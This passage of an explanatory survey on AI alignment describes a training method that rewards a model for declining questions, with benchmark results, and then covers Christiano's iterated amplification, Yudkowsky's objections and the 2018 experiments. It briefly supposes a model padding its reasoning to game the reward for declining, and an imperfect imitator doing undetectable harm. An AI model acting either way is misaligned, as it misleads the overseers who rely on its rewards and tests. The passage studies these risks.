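3. The algorithm removes confident wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. These two steps repeat until progress stops.
4. The algorithm changes the number of steps at which declining starts to pay, then runs expert iteration again. It looks for the setting that maximises 0.8 times the accuracy on attempted questions plus 0.2 times the share of questions attempted.

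Zhao and colleagues compared the result with ordinary expert iteration on an 8-billion-parameter model. BoardgameQA tests logical reasoning, and Blocksworld is a planning task about stacking blocks.

| Benchmark | Ordinary: right | Ordinary: wrong | New method: right | New method: wrong | New method: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | 67.8% | 32.2% | 59.7% | 10.9% | 29.4% |
| MATH | 42.0% | 58.0% | 35.6% | 28.4% | 36.1% |
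| Blocksworld | 71.0% | 29.0% | 74.8% | 6.9% | 18.3% |

Wrong answers fell by at least half on every benchmark, but the model also solved fewer problems on two of them. A simpler approach finished ordinary expert iteration first and then taught the model to decline. On the combined measure, it did equally well on Blocksworld and worse on the other two benchmarks.

The method uses the number of steps to measure effort, assuming that harder problems take more steps. This measure can be wrong; for example, a model could pad its reasoning to earn the reward for declining. Zhao and colleagues also found that the model sometimes declined when its answer was right.

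### Iterated amplification

A judge has to be able to evaluate the finished output, which may be impossible for a task like comparing two designs for a city's transport system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for such tasks, in which the expert is a person with copies of the model as assistants.

1. The person receives a question and breaks it into easier ones, such as what each transport design would cost and whom it would serve.
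2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that answer directly, and the improved model provides the assistants for the next round.

To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, then produces most of the training data.

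Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in 2017, compares this method with AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict the result of a slow search that uses the network itself. Similarly, the model here learns to predict the result of a slow consultation that uses the model itself. But the rules of Go determine who wins, and there is no such outside test for a transport plan. The only standard is the person's judgement about how to split the question and combine the answers.

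Christiano hopes this will produce models that are both very capable and well intentioned. The argument needs three premises.

1. The person and their assistants together give better answers than the model alone, and their intentions are as good.
2. A model that imitates them keeps those good intentions.
3. Errors do not build up over many rounds.

If all three hold and the first model is well intentioned, every later model is more capable than the last and still well intentioned.

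Christiano and colleagues support the first premise by pointing out that the assistants only have to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though their members have careers and rivalries to manage. The copies don't have these problems, and they can work one after another.

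Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that this is enough. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he imagines a team whose members each work for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic. They might have to invent a technique that requires advanced calculus. If they succeed by passing along notes that no member fully understands, no member can tell whether the team is using the technique for good or ill. A team of well-intentioned members could therefore do harm. Christiano replied that bad intentions come from specific pressures during optimisation, so the aim is to combine weak agents in ways that don't create such pressures. He suggested testing simple tasks to settle the disagreement about how far thinking can be divided up.

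The second premise would hold if imitation were perfect, but Yudkowsky argued that perfect imitation is harder than outperforming the original. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. An imperfect copy might pass every test that people can think of and still do something harmful that they can't detect. For example, a program might solve a Rubik's Cube while secretly sending phone signals. Christiano agreed that the plan can't rely on perfect imitation. He proposed having a more capable overseer inspect the model's reasoning, and searching for situations where the model would behave badly. He considered both hard and said he would largely give up hope for the approach if either proved impossible.

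The missing outside test matters most for the third premise. Suppose each answer depends on three assistants' answers and is right only if all three are. If the simplest answers are right 99% of the time, the next four levels are right 97%, 91%, 76% and 44% of the time. The person can prevent this decline only by noticing mistakes. Charlie Steiner, commenting on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, observed that somebody always wins a game of Go, which stops the network from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

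Those experiments used five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network or working out where an item ends up after many identical shuffles. To find the result of 16 shuffles, the expert asks for the result of 8 and then for the result of 8 more. Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a short program that split the questions. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The program demonstrated its method between 6,000 and 24,000 times, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

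This is good evidence that a loop can remain stable without an outside reward, but the tasks were favourable. The program always split questions correctly, and the basic facts it looked up, such as whether two points were connected, were always correct. On some tasks it also rejected assistants' answers that contradicted these facts. The experiments therefore support the third premise when an expert can catch mistakes. They did not test whether people can split up real problems, or whether imitation preserves good intentions.
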